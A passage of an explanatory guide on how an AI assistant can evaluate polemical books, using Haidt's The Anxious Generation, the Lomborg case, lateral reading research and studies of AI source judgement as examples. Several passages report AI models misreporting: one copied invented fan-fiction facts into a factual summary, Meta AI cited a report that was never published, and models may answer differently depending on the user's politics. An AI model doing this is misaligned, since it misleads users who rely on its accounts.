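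To find what a book leaves out, an assistant has to use other sources. News researchers use rival coverage of the same event. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, trained models to find important statements that other outlets carried and the target story lacked. Their best model scored about 89 out of 100 at recognising which statements were important, which is only part of detecting cherry-picking. Rival accounts can also omit the same facts. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that compares a progressive and a conservative reading of the news and lists what both leave out. For stories about Kashmir, the list included independent verification of the casualty figures. The trial had only 15 cases, too few to show how well the method works, but the idea suits books, since friendly and hostile reviewers may both ignore the same fact.

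Slant in wording is easier to detect because the words are on the page. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* that, of the models they tested, a GPT model's judgements of political slant in news articles were closest to human judgements, although people and models still differed systematically. Agreement is also an imperfect measure because the human labellers have their own political views. None of these studies tested a whole political book.

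For *Sold Downstream*, an assistant should write its list before it reads the author's case, because her framing could otherwise shape what seems relevant. For the 41 percent, the list might include inflation, bills in similar cities, rebates, spending on pipes and the trend before the sale. The assistant can then search the text for each item and look up the ones it doesn't find.

An assistant needs a stated standard to decide which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details without guidance, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). A different pair using a written rubric reached 0.66. Kraditor's test can serve as the rubric for a book. Without a rubric, an assistant could easily list thirty things the author left out of any book.

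## Judging the author's theory

Often the most important thing a polemic leaves out is another explanation for its facts. *Sold Downstream* blames the 41 percent rise in bills on private owners who wanted bigger dividends, but replacing worn-out pipes or meeting a regulator's demand for cleaner water would also raise bills. An assistant could confirm the 41 percent figure without learning which explanation is right.

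Nobody can look up the right theory as they would a date, because the available evidence can fit more than one theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Research on social media is an example. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), most researchers accept that political polarisation and social media use are correlated, but they disagree about whether the platforms cause polarisation, amplify it or only make it visible.

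An assistant can still judge a theory by comparing it with its rivals:

1. State the theory in its strongest form. "Private owners always bleed a public service" fails if there is one decent water company. "Private owners raise bills faster when regulation is weak" is harder to refute and fairer to the author.
2. List what the theory predicts, especially beyond the facts it was built to explain.
3. List the rival explanations and what they predict.
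4. Look for evidence on which the predictions differ. If the pursuit of dividends drove the rise, bills should have risen more slowly in publicly owned companies with equally old pipes. The 39 percent rise in the next city therefore says more about the theory than the 41 percent does.
5. Set aside the part that turns on values. Someone can believe that nobody should profit from water even if private companies supply it more cheaply.

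### What *The Anxious Generation* claims

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, published *The Anxious Generation* in 2024. He argues that childhood changed between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers swapped flip phones for smartphones with social media. Tes, a magazine for teachers, quotes him calling this the "largest single factor" behind an international rise in mental health problems. He thinks phones deprive adolescents of sleep and time with other people, fragment their attention and can become addictive, and that social media harms girls in other ways too. He wants no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and much more unsupervised play.

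The book claims that adolescents have become more distressed and that phones are the cause, and it proposes policies that include banning phones. Adolescents could be more distressed for other reasons, and phones could be harmful even if banning them would not work.

The evidence for the trend is strong. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite an international survey of 15-year-olds in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Tes also reports a rival explanation from the podcast host Michael Hobbes, that doctors may have become better at catching depression. That could explain more diagnoses, but it explains the survey results less well because pupils were all asked the same questions. Greater awareness of mental illness may still have changed how they answered.

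Haidt's best-known critic, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, agrees that American teenagers are struggling but disputes his explanation. In UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*, an account of her TED talk, she accepts that sadness and anxiety have risen and that suicide risk has climbed since 2008.

### Rival explanations and the evidence that separates them

Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* in March 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where studies did find a link over time, she thought the teenagers' troubles came first and led them to use social media more or differently. In her talk she named other causes. She called the mental health of parents and other caregivers by far the strongest predictor of a child's, and noted that 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs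 or firearms between 1999 and 2020.

Haidt replied in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic of Teenage Mental Illness*, published on After Babel, where he conceded that sceptics of past panics about young people had been right more often than not. His fullest reply is the 2026 chapter he wrote with Zach Rausch, his chief researcher. It draws on several kinds of study, some of which distinguish between the two theories better than others.

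**Surveys at one point in time** help least in telling the competing theories apart. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Haidt's theory predicts this, but so do the theories that depressed teenagers go online more and that unhappy homes cause both depression and heavy social media use.

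**Studies that follow the same people** can show whether social media use or depression came first. Haidt and Rausch cite American research in which heavier use predicted later depression, and a study of the same group of children in which earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. They also say that the three studies Odgers cited do not support her. Odgers replies that social media does not show up as a major cause in her own long-term studies. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski describe the results of such research as generally small or mixed. Even if a study had a clear result, something else could have caused both the use and the depression, such as a divorce that first drives a child online and later makes her depressed.

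**Experiments** deal with both problems by randomly assigning people to cut down. In a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. However, participants know they have cut down and may expect to feel better. In an earlier analysis of 27 studies, the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed very short breaks with longer ones. When other researchers split his data, breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). Withdrawal symptoms would explain that. But researchers who divide data after seeing the result have many chances to find a pattern, so a trial designed to compare short and long breaks would be more convincing.

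**Natural experiments** compare places that got a technology at different times. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where fast internet arrived, especially among young women. Parents' own troubles are unlikely to explain this, since there is no obvious reason for them to coincide with the arrival of fast internet. But fast internet also brings games, films and pornography, so these studies do not isolate the effect of social media. A study that does isolate it looked at Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006, and found that symptoms of mental illness rose soon afterwards. However, it covered college students using an early website, years before children had social media on their phones.

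**Comparisons between countries** raise problems for both sides. American overdoses cannot explain why loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. But *Happiness and social media* (2026), an extract from that year's World Happiness Report, points out that outside the West young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. If social media did the same damage everywhere, young people's relative happiness should have fallen there too. A defender of Haidt could say that Western teenagers gave up more time with friends, but would need evidence for that.

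Other influences may matter more to individual teenagers. According to Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), which reproduces findings from the report, among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school went with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. That alone does not show what went wrong in the 2010s, because even a strong influence cannot explain a change if it stayed the same.

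### From harm today to the rise in the 2010s

Haidt and Rausch now ask separately whether social media is safe for adolescents today and whether it was a major cause of the rise in mental illness. People arguing over the book often conflate the two questions. Haidt and Rausch consider safety much easier to judge, partly because it includes direct harms such as sexual blackmail and cyberbullying. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to Haidt, complains that he turns to such harms when asked about mental health. The complaint has some force, because social media could harm adolescents in these ways without being a major cause of the rise in mental illness.

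Haidt and Rausch connect the two questions by arguing that harm to millions of people is a change in the population. Some of their numbers need care. An internal Instagram survey found that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million, but 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. The larger problem is that they assume everyone aged 10 to 19, on any platform, has the same experience as young teenagers on Instagram.

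They also set aside the benefits that teenagers report, reasoning that many would report benefits from alcohol too. That is reasonable when judging safety, but not when explaining the trend, which reflects gains as well as losses. Fifty-two percent of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that social media makes them feel more accepted or supported.

Their best argument about scale concerns small effects. They use a wellbeing questionnaire with an average score near 51 and a standard deviation near 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. The trials of cutting down raised wellbeing by about 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.54 points. If Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, then the share of people scoring below 41 before and after is:

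Φ((41 − 51) ÷ 7) ≈ 0.077

Φ((41 − 52.54) ÷ 7) ≈ 0.050

A shift that sounds trivial would thus cut probable depression by about a third, which is a good reason not to dismiss an effect merely because it is small. But the calculation assumes that everyone gains equally, that the gain lasts and that 13-year-olds respond as the trial volunteers did. If the people who gained were mostly those who already felt fine, the number of people scoring below 41 would hardly change.

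Haidt and Rausch think the true effect is even larger, because puberty is a sensitive period and because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Both ideas are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, since a large effect in a trial supports it and a small one can be attributed to the trial's limits. An assistant should therefore look for predictions that could fail. Haidt and Rausch make one when they say a widespread reduction in use would substantially improve the mental health of whole populations.

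On the present evidence, heavy use probably harms some adolescents, and social media may well have contributed to the rise. The evidence is not strong enough to support the claim that social media was the largest single factor.

### Twenty-six claims, rated one at a time

In 2025 a team led by the psychologist Valerio Capraro asked researchers about 26 claims drawn from the book, and Haidt and Rausch helped to refine the wording. *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues) used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions, criticise a summary of the group's answers and then rate a revised version.

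In the first survey, researchers marked each claim "probably true", "probably false" or "don't know", and described the evidence they knew of. The team then wrote a short statement on the evidence for each claim, and the panel rated the statements for accuracy in up to three rounds. More than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines took part and suggested 1,400 references.

In the first survey, "probably true" beat "probably false" on all 26 claims and won a majority on 23, including all six in this table. The final statements were much more cautious:

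| Claim | Final statement on the evidence | Panel rating the statement accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|
| American adolescents' mental health has declined over two decades | There is evidence for this | 99.2% |
| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | It can cause some sleep problems; how far it causes deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | Some preliminary correlations, almost no experiments | 92.2% |
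| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | The size and even the direction of any effect probably depend on the person and setting | 96.7% |
| A minimum age of 16 for social media would benefit mental health | Too little evidence to support or challenge this | 93.7% |
| Phone-free schools would benefit mental health | Evidence too limited and inconsistent | 93.6% |

The percentages are easy to misread. In the paper, 92.2 percent of the experts agreed that the evidence on addiction is thin, but an assistant that skimmed it could report that 92 percent of experts think phones are addictive.

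Haidt and Rausch made a smaller mistake in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*. They wrote that the panel had reached consensus that heavy use can cause sleep deprivation, but the final statement called that unclear. A critic in the comments on After Babel quoted Capraro's own summary, which said there is causal evidence only for sleep problems.

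A single score for the book would have hidden these differences. The panel answered one overall question, about the total effect of phones and social media, and two thirds said the effect depends on context. An average of the 26 ratings would be no better, because it would include the claim that chronic sleep deprivation harms mental health, which every expert accepted but which would be true even without phones.

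An average rating can also hide a weak step in an argument. The theory that phones cause distress by fragmenting attention requires two things to be true: phones fragment attention, and fragmented attention harms mental health. Half of those who answered did not know whether fragmented attention harms mental health. Separate ratings show where the argument is weak, and they let a parent act on the finding about sleep without accepting the rest of the book.

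The study has serious critics. The Ringer's *What experts really think about smartphones and mental health* (2025), an interview with Jay Van Bavel, one of the study's leaders, opens by noting how many researchers the study had angered. Several prominent sceptics, including Odgers, were invited but are not among the named authors, though some may have answered anonymously. Haidt and Rausch report that others left because they found the statements too weak. The claims covered possible harms but not benefits, and more than half the panel worked in the United States.

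Wording was another problem. One commenter on After Babel pointed out that chocolate "can" cause allergic reactions but rarely does, so experts could easily accept a claim that heavy use "can" cause harm. The critic who quoted Capraro added that many participants had reported replicated causal field studies that nobody could then find. This is a good reason to trust the final statements more than the first survey. Capraro and colleagues say that some of the early answers were opinions that went beyond the evidence. In their later abstract, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, they drop "consensus" from the title and say that most of the other claims had insufficient evidence.

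### Age limits, school bans and the cost of being wrong

More than 56 percent of the panel expected each of Haidt's three restrictions to help adolescents, and over 93 percent agreed that the evidence was too preliminary to say. Those answers are compatible, because people can expect a restriction to help while admitting that the evidence doesn't yet show it. Panel members also disagreed about what the evidence had shown. On phone-free schools, one said the evidence of harm from phones during the school day was much more compelling than the statement allowed. Another wrote "No research supports this", citing a 2025 study by Goodyear and colleagues.

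In 2026 Haidt and Rausch wrote that removing phones from schools was beginning to produce educational benefits. Better marks would be a good reason for a ban, but they would not show that a ban reduces depression.

Australia raised the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 in 2025, and Haidt and Rausch think the evidence justifies other countries doing the same. Odgers says early evidence from Australia suggests that the ban lets companies avoid fixing their products, and that teenagers are "too clever for bans". UC Irvine's account gives no figures. If teenagers get round the ban and their use doesn't fall, the results will reveal little about Haidt's causal theory, because they won't show what reducing use would do. An assistant should check whether use fell before treating Australian mental health figures as a test of that theory.

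Even perfect evidence about harm would not settle the policy, because people also have to decide which mistake they would rather risk. Let *p* be the probability that social media is seriously harmful, *H* the cost of leaving a harmful product alone and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the restriction works, it is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

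If a needless restriction is as bad as an unchecked harm, restriction is justified once the probability of harm passes 50 percent, the standard of proof in a civil trial. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to use the civil standard. Yet they call the harm from wrongly trusting social media "catastrophically high" and the harm from wrongly restricting it "not very large", a difference that would justify acting on much weaker evidence.

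Their critics dispute how much harm restrictions would do. Odgers says that bans punish victims by taking away places where they see friends and escape adults who are harming them. Some of Capraro's panel worried about gay and disabled teenagers who find support online, while others thought these groups might gain most from restrictions. How many would lose support is a factual question, but weighing their loss against other children's sleep is a value judgment that an assistant should leave to the user.

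Some objections to phones do not depend on their effects on mental health. A commenter on After Babel wrote that staring at one is "not a good way to spend your life". A parent who agrees can reasonably keep phones out of the house even if Odgers is right about depression.

### When "most specialists reject this" is evidence

An assistant should first check whether specialists actually reject the theory. In 2024 Andrew Przybylski and three colleagues wrote that most scholars had reached a consensus that concerns about general social media use "don't seem warranted". Capraro's first survey makes that hard to believe, even allowing for the sceptics missing from it.

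If most specialists really do reject a theory, how much that counts against it depends on how likely they would be to reject it if it were true. Suppose they reject 90 percent of false theories, and a reader starts out thinking this one has a 50 percent chance of being false. If the specialists follow the evidence and reject only 10 percent of true theories, their rejection should raise the reader's estimate to 90 percent. If they dislike theories of this kind and would reject 80 percent of the true ones too, it should raise the estimate only to about 53 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The same arithmetic applies when specialists endorse a theory that suits them.

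Nobody knows these percentages for a real field, but agreement counts for more when specialists can name the studies that persuaded them, when those studies could have come out the other way, and when people with different politics and training accept them. It counts for less when specialists are really agreeing about what society ought to do. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova raised this worry in her reply to the World Wellbeing Panel, a survey of wellbeing researchers. She called the evidence for major long-run harm "extremely poor" and thought values were influencing expert judgement more than facts.

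Research on violent media shows how a field can overstate its agreement. Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science* describes a 2009 essay that said the vast majority of social scientists in the field accepted that media violence was dangerous, and that treated doubt as irrational. More disagreement emerged over the next decade, so an assistant that had simply counted specialists in 2009 would have been too confident.

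Official reports can also disagree without anyone having misread a study. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared reports on social media from the US Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies, and found that less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped. The National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) says that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The Surgeon General found too little evidence to call the platforms sufficiently safe, and wanted to limit children's access. Both findings can be true, because a lack of evidence for population-level harm does not show that the platforms are safe. An assistant that quotes either report as the view of "the experts" should say whether the missing evidence was of harm or of safety.

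## Using reviews, critics and other outside sources

Few polemics have their claims checked by a panel of more than 120 researchers. *Sold Downstream* might get a few newspaper reviews, an interview with the author and an angry column by a former employee of the water company. Before relying on any of these, an assistant has to find out whether the writer knew the subject and whether they checked any of the book's claims.

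### The experiment behind lateral reading

Much of the case for judging a source by leaving it to consult others comes from one small experiment. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites: 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while five of the historians could not decide and 15 of the students preferred the College. Scored from 0 to 2 on how well they worked out what the College was, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7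 and the students 0.16.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after about half a minute and searched for the organisation's name. Most of the historians stayed and read. Seven of them commented on the references at the bottom, and several took the names of real journals as a sign that the article was trustworthy. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a polemic that has hundreds of endnotes.

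Another task asked who had paid the legal costs of nine pupils who sued California over its rules on teachers' job security. The students were fastest to find a name, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds, but many took it from a campaign website and stopped there. The fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. They read through the search results before clicking on any, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and usually confirmed the name elsewhere. One historian spent nearly three minutes reading a court document that never mentioned the backer. The fact-checkers averaged 3.6 out of 4, against 2.4 for the historians and 2.3 for the students.

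Each group had ten people, so one or two unusual participants could change its average, and two of the historians did work much like the fact-checkers. Participants could also do well on the bullying task by finding out who the College was, without having to find a false statement in its article. A small group with an agenda can publish a correct figure, so lateral reading can help a reader judge how suspicious to be of a figure without showing whether it is right.

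Teachers have since tried lateral reading lessons with their students. Edutopia, an education website, describes a trial in which half the students had six 50-minute lessons and the rest had their usual government classes. After three months, scores had risen by 71 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025), 255 students had a different kind of lesson, on judging evidence within subjects such as history and psychology. The lessons had no lasting effect on how reliable the students thought true and false news stories were. This suggests that the method of teaching matters, though these lessons did not cover lateral reading. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) examines how students reason while they practise.

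### When searching makes people more wrong

Leaving a page helps only if the reader finds something better elsewhere. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people rated recent news stories, in some cases after the researchers had encouraged them to search online. Searching made people more likely to believe the false stories. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* puts the increase at 19 percent among 3,006 people, with consistent results in four repeats. The increase is relative, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would after searching.

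The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. This makes sense for a new story, because reliable outlets may not have covered it yet and the search finds other sites repeating it. But Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources.

Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The results may differ because reliable pages about COVID-19 were plentiful, while a false story from yesterday may have no rebuttal.

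In the first weeks after a polemic comes out, a search will find the publisher's description, extracts, friendly interviews and reviews by people who had only a few days to read the book. *Arming America* won early praise and a major prize that it later lost. An assistant should therefore note the date of every review it uses, and give little weight to the absence of criticism in the month a book comes out.

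### What changes when the source is a book

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons to leave a web page: to see whether someone has already checked the claim, to find its original source, and to learn more about whoever is making it. The last is often the most useful reason on an unfamiliar website but usually the least useful for a book, because the cover names the author and polemicists seldom hide their opinions. The woman reading *Sold Downstream* learned on page one that the author opposed the sale, but she still needs to know whether anyone has compared the 41 percent figure with the company's price lists.

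A partisan review may contain the answer, as Andy Masley's critical post about *Empire of AI* did. An assistant can use a critic's calculation without adopting the critic's opinion of the book.

Copying is harder to deal with, because reviewers read one another and seldom say so. Suppose that a reviewer is four times as likely to call the 41 percent wrong if it is wrong than if it is right, and that the assistant starts with even odds. For reviewers who worked independently, it can multiply:

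odds that the figure is wrong = starting odds × 4 × 4 × 4

One such reviewer raises the probability of an error from 50 to 80 percent, and three independent ones raise it to about 98 percent (64 ÷ 65). But if the second and third repeated the first, they would have said the same thing whether or not the figure was wrong. Each then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 80 percent.

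### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this point about copied opinions in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), an essay on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence. Suppose a retired engineer from the water company calls *Sold Downstream* nonsense and an economist who campaigns for public ownership calls it essential. An assistant could ask:

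1. What arguments does each give, and does either answer the other's? If the economist says nothing about the age of the pipes after the engineer has raised it, that counts against her.
2. Do other experts agree with one of them, and did they reach that view on their own?
3. What do people who can judge expertise think of them? Degrees and professional posts are evidence of this kind.
4. What interests or biases might affect them? The engineer may have a company pension, and the economist may sit on the campaign's board.
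5. How often has each been right before?

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still watch the sky that day and see whether the astronomer was right. A comparable check on a reviewer is whether their earlier complaints about other books led to corrections. Goldman was warier of judging experts by their performance in debates, because a quick and confident speaker may just be good at debating.

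An assistant can often check more than Goldman's layperson can, since it can repeat a calculation or read a cited report. It should save these tests for claims it cannot check directly, such as whether a model of underground water flow is sound.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how popular it is with the public or the editors. This rule, called due weight, guards against false balance. If eleven of twelve careful studies found that private water companies charge more, an assistant that quoted one economist from each side would badly misrepresent the research.

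Due weight works better for theories than for single facts. If ten reviewers repeated the 41 percent figure without checking it and one critic had looked at the price lists, the critic would be the better source. The rule is also hard to apply when a book is new and few reliable sources have discussed it.

### How a Danish committee borrowed its verdict

In 2001 Cambridge University Press published *The Skeptical Environmentalist* by Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish academic who taught statistics. Lomborg argued that environmentalists exaggerate. He wrote that people were living longer and better, pollution was falling, and the huge sums planned for slowing global warming would be badly spent. The book had 2,930 notes and more than 1,800 references. The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Economist praised it.

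Then *Scientific American* gave 11 pages of its January 2002 issue to four specialists, all highly critical. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained that Lomborg gave a range for the cost of climate policies but only one figure, $5 trillion, for the damage from climate change. The articles Lomborg cited had allowed for anything from benefits to catastrophic losses. John Holdren, writing on energy, agreed that the world's energy resources were immense but said that hardly any environmental researchers had claimed otherwise. Thomas Lovejoy, writing on biodiversity, said that Lomborg confused how biologists confirm an extinction with how they estimate extinction rates.

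Three sets of complainants took the book to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, the national body that investigates research misconduct. Its ruling, *Decision regarding complaints against Bjorn Lomborg*, appeared in January 2003. The file ran to 656 pages. A working party of five, including a doctor, a lawyer and an agronomist, could not agree on whether the book was science. One complaint drew heavily on published criticism, including the articles in *Scientific American*.

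The committees considered appointing their own experts. Some members thought this might show whether Lomborg had misled readers on purpose. But the committees decided that new experts "would scarcely be able to add new dimensions to the case", and based their ruling on the complainants' material, "particularly the assessment in Scientific American".

The ruling had several parts, which people soon conflated. The committees wrote that Lomborg's book, if it counted as science, was so one-sided that it objectively fell within the concept of scientific dishonesty. But their rules also required intent or gross negligence, and they did not find enough evidence of either. They therefore did not find him guilty of dishonesty, but held that publishing the book was clearly contrary to good scientific practice.

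The committees also wrote that it was not their job to decide who was right in a professional dispute. Their reasoning was therefore incomplete, because showing that an author chose data one-sidedly requires establishing what the omitted data show, and Lomborg and his critics disagreed about exactly that. Lomborg (2003), in *Bjørn Lomborg Comments on the Ruling From the DCSD*, objected that the committees had decided "without taking a position to the content of the complaints".

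In December 2003 Denmark's science ministry overturned the ruling. According to the US Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004), the ministry held that the committees had no mandate to rule on good scientific practice and had not adequately documented their finding. It added that they had published the finding before hearing Lomborg's comments on it and might have wrongly judged a work of social science by the standards of health science. The ministry did not assess the book's scientific merit. In March 2004 the committees decided not to reopen the case.

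Both sides claimed more than they had won. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, published *Pro-GE author found guilty of 'scientific dishonesty'* (2003), a press release whose headline announced a guilty verdict that had not been given. After the ministry's decision, the libertarian magazine Reason ran *Skeptical Environmentalist Vindicated*, although the decision faulted the procedure and did not show that the book was accurate. Times Higher Education's *Green sceptic retains his job* was more accurate, reporting a "clear breach of the norms for good scientific practice".

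An assistant that searched for the book in early 2003 would have found articles by four specialists, three complaints, a national ruling and news stories around the world. Much of the case against the book rested on those four articles, so the sources were less independent than they looked. The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty (2003) later stressed that all three committees had agreed on the ruling, but all three had used the same file, so their agreement did not amount to three separate checks. The four articles dealt with different subjects, so climate, energy, population and biodiversity had each received roughly one expert check.

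A year later, the same search would have turned up the ministry's decision, and an assistant might have told the user that the authorities had cleared the book. Neither answer would help someone who wanted to know whether Lomborg was right about extinction. The specific criticisms are much more useful because anyone can check them. For example, a reader can see whether his chapter on global warming gives one figure for climate damage or a range, and compare that with the articles he cites. The critics were defending fields that Lomborg had accused of exaggeration, so an assistant should check their points rather than ignore them.

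### How models rate and choose sources

Models can usually recognise a very good or very bad source. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an early version of a study that the journal PNAS later published, compared three models' ratings of 2,302 news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B were given the text of each site's homepage. They agreed with 85 to 97 percent of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings but had more trouble with reliable outlets, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. The models also disagreed about outlets that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, placed in the middle. GPT-4o mini rated 75 percent of those unreliable and Gemini about half.

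All three models were more likely to mark down a reliable outlet if it leaned right. This could reflect bias in the models, the human ratings or both, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone. The models' explanations associated reliability with terms such as "neutral tone" and unreliability with politically charged terms. Polemics and their best critics are not neutral in tone, so a model that relied on such cues would undervalue accurate polemics and accurate attacks on them.

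A model may recognise a bad source and still use it. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and disasters and had a model write about them in the style of Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, Reddit, fan fiction and other sources. They labelled each document with a web address and told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy documents. The table gives three models' failure rates as percentages, with ranges covering different combinations of sources.

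| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is a bad one | 99–100 | 99–100 | 37–71 |
| Give the reliable source's answer when two sources conflict | 10–34 | 1–28 | 3–29 |
| Keep the bad source's claims out of a summary | 20–79 | 41–87 | 5–67 |

In one case Gemini noted that a document was fan fiction and should be used with caution, then included a grant programme from the story in its factual summary. The first row matters most for books, because a single hostile review may be the only page that discusses a particular figure. The test used invented facts, which some models noticed, and all three models have since been replaced by newer ones. But the results are still a good reason for an assistant to name the source of each criticism it repeats, so that a user can see when they all come from one source.

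*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examines which sources assistants choose when they search the web. In the second half of 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. Among the cited sites that had a credibility rating, 71 to 86 percent were credible, depending on the assistant, at most 2.3 percent had low credibility, and the rest were in between. When the user seemed to believe the false claim, GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8 to 2.7 percent, and the other assistants' shares changed less.

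An AI assistant can cite a good page that doesn't support its sentence. The researchers used a Llama model to judge whether cited pages supported the assistants' factual statements, and it rated 86 percent of Perplexity's statements as supported, 85 percent of GPT-5's and 74 percent of Qwen Chat's. A user should therefore open the link before repeating a criticism of a book.

More recent assistants have done well on false news stories. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, journalists and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots in July 2026 about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did. Some of the failed answers included a warning that few readers would reach. Meta AI attributed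 one false claim to a report that the French magazine *Le Point* had never published, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

Both tests were easier than judging a new book, because fact-checkers had already written about the claims. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in 89 percent of the conversations that Vykopal and colleagues collected. Fact-checkers probably haven't written about *Sold Downstream*. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Searching misled people under the same conditions in experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

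### Counting checks instead of opinions

An assistant should look first for the best critic, the one who gives page numbers, documents and calculations that others can check. This is often not the most famous reviewer. Searching for the title with words such as "error" or "misquotes" will find critics that a search for reviews misses, but it will also make the book look worse than it is.

The best defender of a criticised book is someone who answers the critic's specific points. General praise from a friendly newspaper doesn't do this. For example, David Detmer's defence of Howard Zinn identified evidence that Zinn's critic Sam Wineburg had left out, and readers could then look it up. If nobody has answered the critic, the assistant should say so without treating the lack of a reply as an admission that the critic is right.

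The assistant should next look for the author's reply and any correction. An assistant that stopped at Masley's post would have told users about the error in *Empire of AI* but not that Karen Hao had fixed it. Corrections may be on the author's or publisher's website, or only in a later printing.

The assistant can then go through what it has found and ask where each piece got its information. For the 41 percent in *Sold Downstream*, the result might look like this:

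| Outside source | Basis for what it says about the 41 percent | New checks |
|---|---|---|
| Three newspaper reviews | The publisher's press release | 0 |
| A hostile column, which gives 14 percent | An accountant's report | 0 |
| The accountant's report | The company's old price lists | 1 |
| A company statement | The accountant's report | 0 |
| A local reporter's article, which gives about 41 percent | Old bills from 30 households | 1 |
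| The author's reply | Her own calculation, which includes sewerage charges | 0 |

Five of the eight pieces support the author and three do not, but only two contain a new check, and those two disagree. The author's reply adds no check, but it shows where to look for the reason they disagree. If the accountant left out sewerage charges and the household bills include them, both figures could be right. The assistant should look for sewerage charges in the price lists before it tells the woman which number to put in her letter.

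## Keeping the author's politics and the user's opinion out of the verdict

Suppose two people ask an assistant about the 41 percent figure in *Sold Downstream*, and it finds the same price lists and household bills for both. One person mentions that the author is a socialist, and the other says she loved the book. Neither remark changes what the company charged, so both people should get the same answer, though experiments on AI models suggest that they might not.

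### The same text under different names

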